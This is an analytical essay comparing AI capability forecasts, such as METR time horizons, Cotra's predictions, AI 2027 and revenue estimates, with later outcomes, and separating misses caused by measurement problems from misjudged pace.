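In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of it exceeding about 40. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

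With ten months still to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. One reason was the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In addition, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

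On METR's longer suite, published in November, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December. On that estimate, the January forecast was about four months late and the March forecast at least three months early. Newer models have come out since, so the year-end figure may be higher.

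Cotra had also predicted in January that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, that rise implied three doublings, from just under five hours to about 39. This implied forecast was better than either of the two horizon forecasts that Cotra gave.

Forecasts can also overestimate progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. No model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

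METR's original study made the forecast that covers the longest period. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that the study's most important results were a doubling time of six to seven months and a projection that the trend would reach a month of work (167 hours) in 2030. Kwa thought the study had done well on both. But horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, while a seven-month doubling time implies only 2.4-fold growth.

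Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in July 2027, about two and a half years before the start of 2030. Even if growth slowed to the old seven-month doubling time, it would get there in early 2028. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but METR's November figures don't show one yet.

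Some forecasts give time horizons for tasks quite unlike METR's. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon on the same tasks might be only hours or days. METR's measured horizon of a working week can't confirm or refute this forecast, because its suite contains harder kinds of task.

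### When the forecast and the outcome share an error

Checking a forecast against a later score tests whether the forecaster predicted the score. It doesn't test whether the score means what people think it does. Suppose a test multiplies every true horizon A by a factor k. The forecaster extends a trend in measured horizons, so the forecast F contains k, and so does the measured outcome O:

log F − log O = (log A_F + log k) − (log A + log k) = log A_F − log A

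Here A_F is the true horizon the forecaster implicitly predicted. The distortion cancels, however large it is. It also cancels if k grows at a steady rate, because the past trend already includes that growth. A sevenfold overstatement, like the one METR estimated when it compared tests with maintainers' reviews, would not show up as error in a forecaster's record.

METR's scale has another error of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold gains in the horizon are much easier than others. A forecaster who treats them as equally hard will still get a perfect grade if METR's measured horizon reaches the predicted length on the predicted date.

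How accurate AI 2027's time horizon forecast looks depends heavily on the measure. By METR's 80% horizon in early 2026, progress was either on schedule or at two-thirds of the predicted pace. Naam compared the scenario with the success of AI agents on work inside two companies, and found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

That comparison is too harsh, because it probably compares the hours OpenAI's own researchers need with the hours METR's contractors need. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing by that factor leaves a gap of 6 to 22 times. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If they were, the gap would be smaller still, because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Naam's data are also more recent, so some of the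 gap may have opened after the first grading. Still, a forecast can be on schedule by one measure and years early by another.

If a test changes between the forecast and the outcome, the change can show up as forecast error. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the survey respondents had predicted scores on a version that was no longer current by December. This could explain part of their four-month error.

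A change of test can also hide a forecasting mistake. On FrontierMath, respondents started from OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, got about 19% for the same model. The median forecast of 40% implied that the odds of success would roughly double from OpenAI's figure, but the actual result of 40.7% was a tripling of the odds from Epoch AI's. The nearly perfect forecast may therefore have combined a starting point that was too high with an expected pace that was too slow.

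### Outcomes that do not depend on a benchmark

Some outcomes are free of answer keys and human baselines, so they can expose errors that benchmark forecasts hide.

Revenue forecasts are the easiest to check. The survey's median forecast for 2025 was about half the true figure, while AI 2027's prediction for OpenAI was only 10% too low. People seem to have found AI more worth paying for than even the survey's optimistic respondents expected, which is some evidence that benchmark gains reflected useful improvements. Revenue is weaker evidence of what AI can do unaided, because customers also pay for tools that need constant supervision.

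Experiments that measure how much AI speeds people up are a more direct test. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

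This design avoids a problem with METR's earlier experiments, in which developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks. But the 1.8-fold gain is over an older model, while forecasts of uplift compare working with AI to working without it. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. The result also covers only one task, and a computer can measure success on that task in seconds.

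Companies sometimes announce goals with dates, which serve as forecasts. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. That month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. By "intern" it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

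The definition doesn't specify a success rate. If success falls with task length as slowly as it does for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, the agents that completed 46% of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks would complete about 22% of three-day tasks. That rate may satisfy the definition, but few managers would accept it from an intern. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and an outside check would be more informative if OpenAI set the required success rate in advance.

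In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. Anyone who had taken the top scores on that index as a sign that AI would soon work at that level would have forecast it too early.

In mathematics, by contrast, one forecast was much too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that, at the end of the year, AI would still be unable to write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. AI has since solved famous open problems. But a computer can check a proof, so this success does not remove the concern about gradable tasks.

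80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists similarly mixed evidence. It includes very rapid growth in AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing difficulty with running a business.

### Which misses came from measurement

A miss is a measurement error to the extent that better data would have corrected it, even if the forecaster had reasoned the same way. If the miss would remain with better data, the forecaster misjudged the pace of AI. The table applies this test to the larger misses, using corrections from earlier sections where they exist.

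| Forecast | Size of the miss | Part that measurement can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | 6 months late | About 3 months |
| Eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | 8 months early | About 3 months |
| Cotra's 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 4 months late | Under a month |
| Cotra's revision to over 100 hours | At least 3 months early | About 2 months |
| Cybench at the end of 2025 | 11 months late | Up to about 4 months |
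| One-month horizon in 2030 | About 2.5 years late | A few months |

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold.

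METR's change of task suite explains the difference for the eight-hour horizon. The new suite, TH1.1, raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214, so eight hours is 1.2 doublings away instead of 1.8. The table uses 131 days per doubling.

Cotra's March revision started from a horizon that was probably too long. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 96 hours at the end of December, close to Cotra's figure. Starting from Alexander Barry's corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes gives 61 hours, close to what the longer suite suggests. Cotra's January forecast started from about five hours, which was nearly right, but underestimated the growth rate. Cotra assumed that horizons would double about twice a year, and they doubled more than three times.

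Cybench has only 40 tasks, so chance typically moves a score near 80% by about six points. Chance could account for some of the 20-point miss, but the respondents' explanations suggest that most of it came from poor judgment.

The largest forecast error is the one that measurement problems explain least. The horizon in November 2026 would have to be about 4 hours, one-tenth of what METR found, for the original trend to reach 167 hours (one month of work) at the start of 2030. Halving METR's current estimate would delay the date when the horizon reaches one month by less than four months. ErnestScribbler found that no way of handling human completion times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, whereas the doubling time has fallen by about half since the original study.

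The faster pace was already visible in 2025, when METR's study also reported a doubling time of 104 days over a shorter recent period. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon gives April 2027, within three months of the date the current trend implies. METR's researchers had good reason to prefer the long-run trend, since the recent one rested on few models, but the choice of trend affected the forecast far more than any error in the horizons.
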